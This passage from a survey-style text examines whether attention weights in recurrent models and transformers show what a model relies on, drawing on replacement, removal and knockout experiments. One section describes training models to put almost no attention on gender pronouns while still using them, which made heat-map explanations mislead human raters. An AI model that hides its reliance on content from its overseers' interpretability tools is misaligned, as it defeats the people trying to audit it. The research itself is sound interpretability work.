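A position can hold several contents, and a head may pass on only some of them. Elhage and colleagues multiply the head's value and output matrices into one to see which contents it passes on. The combined matrix shows what the head would write if it gave a position all of its weight. The attention weights determine only how much of this the head adds.

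The content that earns a position a high attention weight can differ from the content the head copies from it. Suppose the residual stream at "plates" has three numbers: 3 for being plural, 1 for being the subject and 2 for naming crockery. Two heads each give "plates" a weight of 0.9. If the first head's matrix keeps only plurality and the second's keeps only crockery, the first writes 2.7 for plurality and the second writes 1.8 for crockery. Neither passes on the fact that "plates" is the subject, even if that was why its key matched their queries.

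Real heads have to be selective in this way because they usually read 64 or 128 dimensions of a residual stream that is some 10 to 100 times wider. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) looked for features in directions that a matrix effectively ignores, and found some that value matrices mostly do not read. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb forms. Such a head could supply the information the model needs to choose "are", but its attention weights would look the same if it copied information about crockery instead.

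The separation also explains a kind of mistake that Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer models. A head can help such a model complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" by attending from "in" or "at" back to "keep" and making "mind" and "bay" more likely. But it then also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, because "in" or "at" affects only how much the head takes from "keep", not what it takes.

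By the time a head reads a position, most of the content there may also have come from other tokens. Using gradients, which measure how sensitive one quantity is to small changes in another, Brunner and colleagues estimated how much each input token contributed to BERT's vectors. A position's own token contributed a median of 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. Yet a learned linear transformation, followed by a search for the nearest match in the sentence, still identified 93% of tokens in the last layer. So it isn't wrong to label a position with its word, but the label may leave out most of what a head reads there.

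This weakens both steps. A head can give "plates" a high weight without reading its plurality. It can also give "plates" a low weight and still get the plurality from "cupboard", where that information may by then be available.

### Influence without winning

A token can affect the next word even if no head attends to it. Its vector stays in the residual stream at its own position, and the model can convert it directly into scores for the next word. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which makes "Obama" likely without any attention, so every head at "Barack" could attend to other tokens.

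Tokens can also act through intermediate positions. In the worked example of a single head, the head gave "plates" a weight of 0.665 when it updated "in". Suppose a head in the next layer gives "in" a weight of 0.8 and "plates" a weight of 0.05 when it updates "cupboard". If both heads copy plurality faithfully, the route through "in" has an effective weight of 0.8 × 0.665, or about 0.53, more than ten times that of the direct route. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair of heads a virtual attention head. Virtual heads did not play a significant role in their small two-layer models, but the number of possible virtual heads grows quickly with depth.

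Content can also travel through other heads in the same layer, and the layer sums the outputs of all its heads. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves that a later layer can't recover each head's contribution from the sum alone, because infinitely many combinations give the same total. The outputs can stay distinct if the heads write in separate directions.

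A more indirect kind of influence works through queries and keys. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Byron" and later "Ada" again. In the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analysed, a head in the first layer can record at "Byron" that the previous token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in the second layer attends to "Byron" because of that record and makes "Byron" more likely as the next word. The first "Ada" may get hardly any weight from the second-layer head, even though it is the reason that head attends to "Byron". The broadcast in He and Wu's model had a similar effect when it redirected a module's attention from Jeff's record to Bill's.

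A content can even determine a model's answer by receiving less weight than another content. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) describes artificial tasks in which each input had nine segments and only one of them determined the correct class. A small network scored the segments, a softmax turned the scores into weights, and a classifier saw only the weighted average. In one task with three classes, the trained model was 100% accurate, but the relevant segment had the highest score only about 67% of the time. It usually scored highest for two of the classes, but for the third an irrelevant segment tended to score higher, which shifted the average enough for the classifier to recognise that class. In another task, a more flexible classifier could have succeeded with an equal weight of one ninth on every segment.

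These routes mainly weaken the inference from no weight to no influence. The example from Pandey and colleagues also weakens the inference from high weight to influence, because the segment with the highest weight sometimes had no bearing on the correct answer. The example is artificial, but it came from ordinary training, and Pandey and colleagues point out that weights that always picked out the right segment would have worked just as well.

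### A model simple enough to solve

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a classifier of film reviews with a single attention layer and derived formulas for two other ways of explaining its output. One uses gradients, and the other removes words. Each head combines the words into an average, and a final layer turns the average into a score, which is positive for a favourable review. For a model with one head, the gradient with respect to the initial vector $e_t$ of word $t$ is

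$$\nabla_{e_t} f=\alpha_t\left[W_v^{\top}W_\ell^{\top}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_\ell\,(v_t-\bar v)\,W_k^{\top}q\right]$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the word's weight, $v_t$ its value, $\bar v$ the head's output, $q$ the query and $d$ the length of a key. The matrices $W_v$ and $W_k$ produce values and keys, and $W_\ell$ is the final layer. The first term in the brackets covers the change in the word's value, and the second covers the change in its key, which alters its weight. The change in weight matters only if the word's value differs from $\bar v$, much as in the formula for deletion.

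Both terms of the gradient are multiplied by the weight, which helps to explain why attention and gradients sometimes agree. A word with no weight has a gradient of zero, so in this model no weight does imply no influence for small changes. But the model has only one layer and no residual stream to carry a word around the attention head. Lopardo and colleagues caution that even the correlation between weights and gradients may disappear in deeper models.

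The inference from weight to influence is weaker, because the term in brackets can be large or small, positive or negative. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish a word that makes a review seem favourable from one that makes it seem unfavourable. In one review, "popular" ranked as the most important word by both the average and the maximum of the weights over all the heads, but not by the other methods.

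The method that removes words, LIME, replaces random sets of them with a placeholder and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. Lopardo and colleagues show that the coefficient it gives a word is approximately

$$\beta_t\approx\tfrac{3}{2}\,W_\ell\,(\alpha_t v_t-\alpha_{h,t}v_{h,t})$$

where $h$ stands for the placeholder in the same position. The coefficient compares what the word and the placeholder each add to the score, so it includes the value and the final layer as well as the weight. If the final layer cancels the word's value, so that $W_\ell v_t=0$, Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the weight has no influence, however large it is.

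That conclusion is too strong for a head that concentrates on one word. Suppose that three words have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the final layer turns their values into 0, −2 and 3. The review's score is −0.3, and the first word adds nothing to it. If the first word is removed and the other weights grow to 0.75 and 0.25, the score falls to −0.75. The first word had reduced the effect of the others by taking weight from them. The gradient formula includes this effect in its second term, but the formula for LIME leaves it out, because its proof assumes that attention scores stay within fixed limits as texts get longer. Each weight then becomes small, and removing one word barely affects the rest. In a head where one word takes most of the weight, that word can change the verdict without any of its content reaching the final layer. Such influence gives no reason to think that the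 word's content became available to anything.

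## Experiments that replace the weights

In 2019, researchers began to dispute whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In the main experiments, they replaced a trained model's attention weights with others and checked whether the output changed. The algebra already shows that many sets of weights can give a head the same output. The researchers wanted to know how often this happens in models trained on real tasks, and what follows when it does.

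### The case against the heat map

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models much simpler than a transformer. A recurrent network read a text word by word in both directions and produced a vector for each word. A single attention layer averaged these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. Each prediction therefore had only one set of attention weights, which researchers often displayed as a heat map over the words. The models classified film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, answered questions about short stories and news reports, and predicted whether one sentence followed from another.

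Jain and Wallace asked whether such a heat map is a faithful explanation, one that shows why the model actually made its prediction. They reasoned that if it is, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

To compare the weights with other measures, they ranked the words of each text by weight, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed when they left the word out. They computed Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation between weights and gradients ranged from about 0.1 on the 20 Newsgroups data, where the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, to 0.47 on discharge summaries that the model judged not to show diabetes. On most tasks it was around 0.4, which means the two rankings put about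 70% of word pairs in the same order. The correlations between weights and leave-one-out scores were similar. Gradients and leave-one-out scores usually agreed with each other better than either agreed with the weights.

Agreement was much higher when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processed each word separately. The correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on 20 Newsgroups, and from 0.17 to 0.84 on one of the question-answering tasks. Part of this rise follows from the arithmetic, because each word's gradient in such a simple model is a multiple of its weight, as in Lopardo and colleagues' classifier. But agreement with the leave-one-out scores also rose, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network had lowered agreement because it mixes information from all the words before the attention layer is applied.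 The weight on "waste" then applies to a vector that may describe much of the review.

To find out whether different weights would change the predictions, they first shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change. Many predictions barely moved, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost the same. In simplified form, for one alternative set of weights $\alpha'$, the search was

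$$\max_{\alpha'}\ \text{JSD}(\alpha',\hat\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\alpha'),\hat y(\hat\alpha)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\hat\alpha$ stands for the model's own weights and $\hat y$ for its prediction. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are, from 0 to about 0.69. TVD, the total variation distance, measures the change in the prediction, which with two classes is the change in probability. The limit ε was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering.

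The search often found weights that were almost as different from the originals as possible. One model gave a hostile film review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative, and put much of its weight on "waste", from "what a waste of time". Weights that emphasised "was" instead also gave 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible, and that highlighting either would mislead.

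Diabetes was an exception. When a model judged that a patient had the disease, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search for different weights that preserved the prediction found only similar ones. Jain and Wallace think that a few words in these summaries were near-certain signs of diabetes, so the prediction changed sharply if the model did not attend to them. When the model found no diabetes, very different weights gave nearly the same prediction.

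Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth for importance, that irrelevant words may lower the correlations, and that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights. They added that some predictions may have several good explanations, but thought that a model should then highlight all of them.

### An explanation or the only one

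Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. They argued that attention weights depend on the rest of the model, because a trained attention layer computes them and the other layers learned their parameters alongside it. Jain and Wallace had broken this dependence and searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any one model would produce all those weights.

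They also objected that attention may provide one of several possible explanations. Different sets of weights over a long film review can easily give the same verdict, and the existence of another explanation does not make the first one false.

The strength of this objection depends on what an explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish faithful explanations, which describe how the model reached its output, from plausible ones, which make sense to people but may not describe that process. If the aim is plausibility, several explanations can be good at once, and the way to test them is to ask people. If the aim is faithfulness, they saw value in Jain and Wallace's demand for a single explanation, because if very different weights can accompany the same prediction, the weights alone do not show how the model gets from input to output. Only faithfulness matters for claims about influence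 and access, because those claims concern what happened inside the model.

But an explanation can be faithful without being unique in the sense that Jain and Wallace's search tests. In the run they described, the model put its weight on "waste". The weights that favoured "was" belong to a hypothetical run, so they are not a competing explanation of the actual one.

### Four further tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on the classification tasks. They first checked whether the tasks needed learned weights by training models that gave every word the same weight. They measured performance with F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases that a model finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are correct, and have a maximum of 1. On AG News, a set of news articles, models scored 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned weights. On Diabetes, they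 scored 0.706 with equal weights and 0.775 with learned weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news tasks from their other tests.

That verdict does not settle the question of influence, because a model may use something that a differently trained model can do without. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) compared training models with equal weights to imposing equal weights on a model that had learned its own. On IMDb, a set of long film reviews, the first lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, while the second lowered it by 6.3. Neuroscientists have found the same difference in songbirds. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but birds with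 permanent damage there recover. Training with equal weights tests whether the task requires learned weights, but researchers have to replace the weights after training to find out whether a particular model relied on them.

The second test measured how much weights vary by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point. The weights stayed surprisingly similar on SST, a set of short film-review sentences. They varied widely on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, so the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there are less impressive.

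In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed the weights from one model on a simpler network. This network processed each word separately, with no access to its neighbours, and then used the weights to average the results. If the weights were larger for informative words, the network should do well.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
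| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Learned by the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better on every task with the recurrent model's weights than with equal weights, and better than with the weights it learned itself. The recurrent model's weights therefore carried some information about which words matter, even for a model that had not produced them. But the margin on SST was small, at 0.824 against 0.812.

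The adversary in the last row came from the fourth test, which answered the complaint that Jain and Wallace had found weights but no model that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to imitate the first one's predictions while keeping its weights as different as possible. For each text, it minimised

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

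where *a* is the adversary, *b* is the original model and KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights. A larger λ rewards greater differences.

Such models exist. On IMDb, an adversary matched the original model's score of 0.906, though its weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.405 on a scale that ends at 0.69. But the weights could not always change freely, which the search on individual texts had not revealed. On Diabetes, an adversary could reach a distance of 0.409 with no loss in score, but pushing the distance to the maximum reduced its score from 0.775 to about 0.64. On SST, the weights could change almost arbitrarily with little loss in score.

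Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the adversaries' weights were not equally good explanations because they worked poorly as guides. The same results also count against reading weights as evidence of influence. In the setting used for the guide test, the SST adversary itself scored 0.815, but the simple network scored only 0.592 with the adversary's weights, compared with 0.812 with equal weights. So a model can perform well even when its weights point away from the informative words, probably because its recurrent network has already carried information from those words elsewhere.

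The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that, on some tasks, very different weights can produce the same predictions, and they warned against treating attention as the only faithful account of a prediction. They also showed that ordinary training produces weights that are far from arbitrary. This matters for using the weights as evidence, because evidence need not be infallible.

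### Models trained to hide what they use

An adversary that merely has to differ from another model may end up with odd-looking weights. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, set a more practical goal. They chose words that a model should not appear to use, such as "he" and "Ms.", and trained it to give them little attention while still making accurate predictions. They did this by adding a penalty to the training objective:

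$$\mathcal{R}=-\lambda\log\big(1-\alpha^{\top}m\big)$$

The vector *m* marks the forbidden words, so $\alpha^{\top}m$ is their total weight. With λ at 1, the penalty is 2.30 for a total of 0.9 and 0.01 for a total of 0.01.

In one task, the correct label for a biography depended entirely on whether its pronouns were male or female. Without the pronouns, BERT reached 72.8% accuracy. With them, an ordinary BERT model got every biography right, and at least one head gave nearly all its weight to the pronouns. After training with the penalty, the pronouns' share was below 0.001% in every head that Pruthi and colleagues measured, but accuracy was still 99.9%, so the model must have been using the pronouns. The researchers had also blocked attention between the pronouns and the other words, so that only the classification token, whose vector the classifier reads, could attend to both.

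Pruthi and colleagues traced how information from the pronouns got through in simpler models. In one model, a recurrent network passed it to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When they set the weights on the pronouns to zero after training, this model still classified over 99% of biographies correctly. The accuracy of a model with no recurrent network fell to about 50% in the same test. That model had compensated for the pronouns' low weights by making their vectors much longer.

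Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students heat maps from models that predicted whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. All the models relied partly on gender. With ordinary weights, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated weights, the figure fell to 0%, but the students rated the heat maps almost as trustworthy (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00), so these explanations were plausible but unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial weights also brought the figure to 0%, but the students gave them the lowest possible rating because most of the attention usually went to a single uninformative word.

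These models are stronger evidence against inferring no influence from a low weight than against inferring influence from a high one. Unlike ordinary models, they were trained to give low weights to content they used, so the results do not show how often low weights mislead in practice. But anyone who relies on a low weight needs to know how the model was trained.

### Repeating the tests on transformers

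The correlation test has not worked well for transformers. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared several measures of importance and found that they agreed little with one another, especially on a transformer. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) found the same and concluded that it makes little sense to require attention to agree with methods that disagree among themselves. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence against the weights, and a high one would not validate them.

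Replacing the weights usually does more damage in transformers than in the early models. Vashishth and colleagues explain why it often did so little in those models. When a recurrent model classifies a single text, its attention layer uses the same learned query every time, so it acts as a fixed filter on the words. In tasks with two texts, the weights on one depend on the other. In one such task, imposing equal weights on a recurrent model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another lowered its accuracy from 75.7% to 32.8%. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the weights also changed the answers to news questions considerably in Jain and Wallace's own experiments, which fits this pattern. In a transformer, every position has its own query even when there is only one text, and shuffling the weights in BERT's layers substantially reduced its performance on single texts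 as well.

Much of what a transformer's attention weights do, however, does not depend on the particular text. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) averaged each head's attention weights over many texts and used those averages for every input. They kept the rest of the model fixed and trained a new classifier on its outputs. Replacing all the attention weights in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa reduced performance by 8% on average, and replacing half of them usually reduced it little or not at all. Models that performed better tended to lose more. The loss also varied greatly between tasks. The smaller RoBERTa model's score stayed at 0.93 for labelling parts of speech but fell from 0.47 to 0.31 for judging whether sentences were grammatical.

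This means that many high weights recur regardless of the text, so they are weak evidence that a head selected a particular content. Attention still contributed, because fixed weights also move information between positions. When each token could attend only to itself, the score for recognising names was only 0.55, compared with 0.89 for the averaged weights and 0.92 for the originals.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's guide test has a counterpart in transformers that process images. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) copied the attention weights of a trained model into a new one, which had to learn everything else itself. The new model classified 85.1% of images correctly, compared with 83.0% for a model trained from scratch and 85.7% for one that inherited all the trained parameters. However, in *Attention Transfer Is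 Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested attention patterns from 11 families of models and found that patterns from four of them made the new model worse, by up to 5.1 percentage points. The failure was reversed in all four when the new model was given the architectural components that the original had used, without their trained settings. Whether the same patterns helped or harmed thus depended on the network around them, which supports the claim that weights are not free-standing.

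Engineers change attention in text-generating language models to give a chosen passage more influence on the output. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes several ways to do this for instructions, such as adding a fixed bonus to their attention scores in every head or guaranteeing them a minimum share of attention. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) tested two steering methods on prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. The methods scored 99.02 and 97.16 out of 100 with Qwen3-4B, and steering generally improved on the unmodified models. So raising the weights on a passage can make the output depend on it more. But these methods alter many heads at once, often strongly, so their success doesn't show how much we can infer from a naturally high weight in one head.

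An effect on the output also does not show that the positions with the most weight supplied the useful information. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that produce a series of internal vectors before they answer a question about an image. They took questions that the models answered correctly only with this extra step, left the step out, and changed only how attention was spread over the image during the answer. Using the more concentrated weights from the missing step recovered 36% to 47% of the correct answers, depending on the model. Equally concentrated weights on random parts of the image recovered 33% to 42%, and the differences were too small to be reliable with only 18 to 78 questions per model. Concentrating attention clearly changed the answers, but using the missing step's positions instead of random ones had no demonstrable effect. Weights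 aimed at the part of the image that the question was about recovered somewhat more answers, 49% to 60%.

### What a replaced weight can show about access

Jain and Wallace found that very different weights can give the same prediction. The words with the highest weights may still have influenced that prediction, so the result does not rule out that they gained access. Suppose that a review contains "dull" and "waste", that the final layer turns the vector at either word into a score of −4, and that every other word scores 0. If the weights are 0.90 for "waste", 0.05 for "dull" and 0.05 for all the other words together, the review scores −3.8, which corresponds to a 2.2% probability of being favourable. Swapping the weights of "waste" and "dull" does not change the score or the probability. But "waste" supplied −3.6 of the −3.8 in the original run. If we delete it and rescale the remaining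 weights to 0.5 for "dull" and 0.5 for the other words, the probability rises to 11.9%.

Both "dull" and "waste" carry the same content, that the reviewer disliked the film. Moving the weight from one to the other lets that content reach the final layer by another route, so the unchanged prediction doesn't show that the model ignored it. This may also have happened with "waste" and "was", since the recurrent network could have carried the reviewer's opinion to both positions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes only that seeing an attention pattern does not prove it necessary, and a content can be used without being necessary.

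A test that looks only at predictions also misses some influence. A score of about −4.6 gives a probability of 0.010 and a score of −6 gives 0.002, so replacement weights could shift the score by 1.4 and still count as leaving the prediction unchanged. In a transformer, later components can also hide an effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* notes that after researchers disable attention heads, later parts of the network partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs.

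A change in the prediction is easier to interpret, but it is still limited evidence about the content with the highest weight. Moving weight takes it from one position and gives it to another, and either the loss or the gain could have changed the prediction. If a head gives 0.9 to a first token whose value is close to zero, moving that 0.9 to "terrible" may reverse the model's classification of a review, although the first token had contributed almost nothing. Shuffling may have damaged BERT's performance partly in this way. The design can therefore show that an output depends on how a head divides its weight, but attributing the effect to the content with the highest weight requires changing that content alone. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reports a stronger objection from Grimsley and colleagues, who hold that it is impossible to intervene on attention while keeping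 all other variables the same. This is too strong for Jain and Wallace's models, where the word vectors stayed fixed while the weights changed, but it applies to a deep transformer, where altering an early layer also changes the queries, keys and values of every later one.

The recurrent classifiers of 2019 could not show access to a workspace, because their attention layer passed its result to a single final layer that made a single prediction. Even a word that completely determined the prediction was available to only one process. A language model can use the same content in many ways, but the steering experiments scored only one answer to each prompt, and a content that made no difference to that answer might still have been available for a different question. He and Wu's test with three receiving modules came closer to testing access because it checked several uses of the same content.

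## Experiments that remove attended items or compare outcomes

Some experiments remove the items that received the most attention weight and measure how much the model's output changes. If high weights are good evidence of influence, removing these items should usually change the output more than removing others. Unlike experiments that replace the attention weights, these test the weights the model itself produced.

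### Removing the sentence with the highest weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran this test on text classifiers at about the same time as Jain and Wallace's experiments. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp. The main design had one attention layer that combined words into sentences and a second that combined sentences into a document. Serrano and Smith set the highest weight in the second layer to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the rest of the model. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight.

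Removing the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing the random one, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were close. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the model's decision. Only the removal of the highest weight changed it in 7.6% to 12.2% of texts, and only the random removal did in about 1% to 3%. Removing the highest weight was thus about three to nine times as likely as the random removal to be the only one that changed the decision. A higher weight is fairly good evidence that one sentence had more influence than another, but poor evidence that the decision depended on that sentence.

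The small number of flips surprised Serrano and Smith, because most of these documents had ten sentences or fewer. Redundancy is part of the explanation. As with "dull" and "waste", several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

To allow for this, they removed items in order from the highest weight down until the decision flipped. They compared this with an order based on gradients, which ranks items by how strongly the decision depends on small changes in their weights. In every model that mixed context into its word vectors before attention, the gradient order flipped the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models that attended directly to individual words, often hundreds of them, many decisions did not flip until long after the high-weighted words were removed.

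Decisions flipped much sooner when each word's vector could include information from only its two neighbours on either side than when a recurrent network read the whole text, and sooner still when there was no mixing of context at all. Without mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. On Amazon reviews, each order had to remove more than half of the words in at most 12.4% of cases. As in Jain and Wallace's experiments, the weights were a better guide when each position carried information from only its own word.

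### Blocking attention between positions

Zeroing one weight in one head of a transformer removes very little, because other heads and layers can read the same position. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced a stronger intervention called attention knockout, which blocks one position from attending to chosen others in every head of several consecutive layers. It does this by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax. Only attention moves information between positions, so the knockout should damage the prediction if it depends on information that has to move between those positions at those layers.

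Researchers tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 factual prompts that the model completed correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". Blocking the last position from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct word by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the rest of the prompt lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position apparently received information about what was being asked first, and information about the subject later.

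By then, the vector at the subject's last token carried much more information than the subject's name. When Geva and colleagues mapped such vectors to the words most strongly associated with them, "Iron Man" yielded "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject were related to it. They also found evidence of what content reached the last position. For 68.2% of the prompts given to GPT-2, the output of at least one attention layer at that position already favoured the model's eventual answer over every other word. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this share to 30.2%.

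None of these results relied on the size of the attention weights. Where knockouts matter can differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen models, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward networks to factual recall at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues had found that feed-forward networks contributed most.

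A knockout can also miss information that takes another route. Geva and colleagues blocked attention in several layers at once, partly because the information might already have moved in an earlier layer. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports that even blocking every text layer can be insufficient in models that answer questions about images. When the final position could not attend to the question in any of those layers, the models still answered, although their answers changed. Tokens between the question and the answer, such as punctuation, already held the question's content, and the final position could read it from them. The knockout therefore measured the effect of reading the question directly, so a small effect would have been weak evidence that the question was unavailable.

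### Comparing weights with effects in the same model

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, measured both attention weights and causal effects in Laya, a 28-layer model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a short name and a description. A special token, the marker, precedes each option, and the model computes the option's score there. To test whether Laya relied on the names, the researchers moved each name to another option's description. One fine-tuned version then chose the option with the correct name but the wrong description in 66.9% of 320 questions. Blocking the markers from attending to their own options' names in layers 14 to 17 reduced this rate to 16.2%, while accuracy with the names in their original places stayed at 90%.

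The names had this effect without receiving the most attention. In the layers that attended most to the names, an option's own name received an average of 12.3% of its marker's attention. The question received an average of 27.4% in the middle layers, and the text received 24.2% in layer 12 and more in later layers. But blocking attention to the question or the text in any group of four layers changed how often the model followed the name by less than three percentage points.

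Accuracy remained at 90% even when the researchers blocked the markers from attending to the text in all 28 layers. Since the questions were about the text, its content must have reached the scores by some other route, perhaps through the words of the options or through two further layers that mix information at the end.

Across groups of four layers, the average weight on the name correlated fairly well with the effect of blocking it (rank correlation 0.73), although there were only 13 groups and they overlapped. Across the 448 individual heads, the correlation between a head's weight on the name and the effect of disabling the head was 0.01. This is an imperfect test of what a head took from the name, because disabling a head removes everything it does. Still, disabling any single head changed the rate by at most 8.8 points, even though one head gave the name 74.8% of its attention.

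Khan and colleagues also trained versions of Laya on examples with altered names, to teach the model to rely on the descriptions. One version followed the name in only 11.2% of the 320 questions, but its attention to names was distributed over the layers almost as before (rank correlation 0.96). When the researchers blocked attention to the descriptions, the models trained this way followed the name in 56% to 58% of questions, so they were still using the names. Similar attention weights thus accompanied very different behaviour, because the description now had more influence than the name.

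*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) shows that weights and effects can also diverge when a softmax selects among the outputs of earlier layers instead of positions. In the feed-forward parts of one such model, the current block of layers received 60.3% of the weight, and the initial token vectors received less than half as much. Removing the block's output lowered the correct answer's log probability by 1.25, while removing the token vectors lowered it by 6.38. Another source received 8.5% to 9.9% of the weight but had no detectable effect.

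Attention weights contain useful information about which parts of the input influence the output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats each head's weights as a separate feature and learns how to combine them to predict the effect of removing parts of the input. The resulting method, AT2, attributes outputs to their sources about as well as earlier methods that need much more computation. This is strong evidence in favour of attention weights, as long as researchers first learn how much to trust each head. An average over all the heads, or one conspicuous head, may be a much poorer guide.

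### Similar attention, different outcomes

If a pattern of attention explains an outcome, the pattern should be more common when the outcome occurs than when it does not. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, made this comparison for instructions not to use a certain word. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to complete 2,500 prompts with one word while avoiding the most natural answer. For instance, it might have to name the capital of France without using "Paris". It produced the forbidden word in 624 cases and avoided it in 1,876.

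The model gave more attention to the forbidden word, such as "Paris", than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes. The pattern was therefore slightly more common when the model obeyed, and the corrected version of Rana's paper concludes that it cannot be a mechanism of failure. The first version did not include the measurement for successes.

The instruction also received almost the same amount of attention in failures as in successes. Rana compared prompts where, without the instruction, the model would have given the forbidden word with a probability of at least 0.8. Averaged over heads and layers, the forbidden word in the instruction received a weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both. But the instruction lowered the probability of the forbidden word by 0.90 in successes and by only 0.19 in failures.

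Equal attention is less puzzling if the model has to use the forbidden word in both cases, since avoiding "Paris" requires information about which word to avoid. The weights may therefore be good evidence that the model read the word, without showing whether including it in the instruction helped to suppress it or made the model more likely to say it. An average over all heads could also hide a few in which attention did differ.

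Successes and failures diverged in the last layers, where the feed-forward networks pushed harder towards the forbidden word in failures than in successes, and attention pushed against it less. Rana also replaced the residual stream at the answer position with the one from a run without the instruction. In successes, doing this at the last layer raised the probability of the forbidden word by 0.38, because it removed the suppression. In failures, it lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the instruction had made the word more likely. Replacing only one layer's attention output had much less effect, changing the probability by at most 0.10 in either direction.

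### Discarding stored tokens by attention score

Engineers carry out removal experiments on a large scale when they discard entries from the key-value cache to save memory. Many methods keep the tokens that have received the most attention, on the assumption that the model doesn't need the others. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, tested this assumption with two models on 16 tasks involving long texts, including question answering, summarisation and writing code. The models could keep only half of their cache. They compared selecting tokens by attention alone with selecting them by attention multiplied by the size of each token's value vector. The table gives the average over the 16 tasks, a crude summary because the tasks use different measures.

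| Entries kept | LLaMA2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32.7 | 31.8 |
| Half, by total attention received | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| Half, by total attention × value size | 32.2 | 31.5 |
| Half, by recent attention | 31.7 | 29.7 |
| Half, by recent attention × value size | 32.4 | 31.3 |

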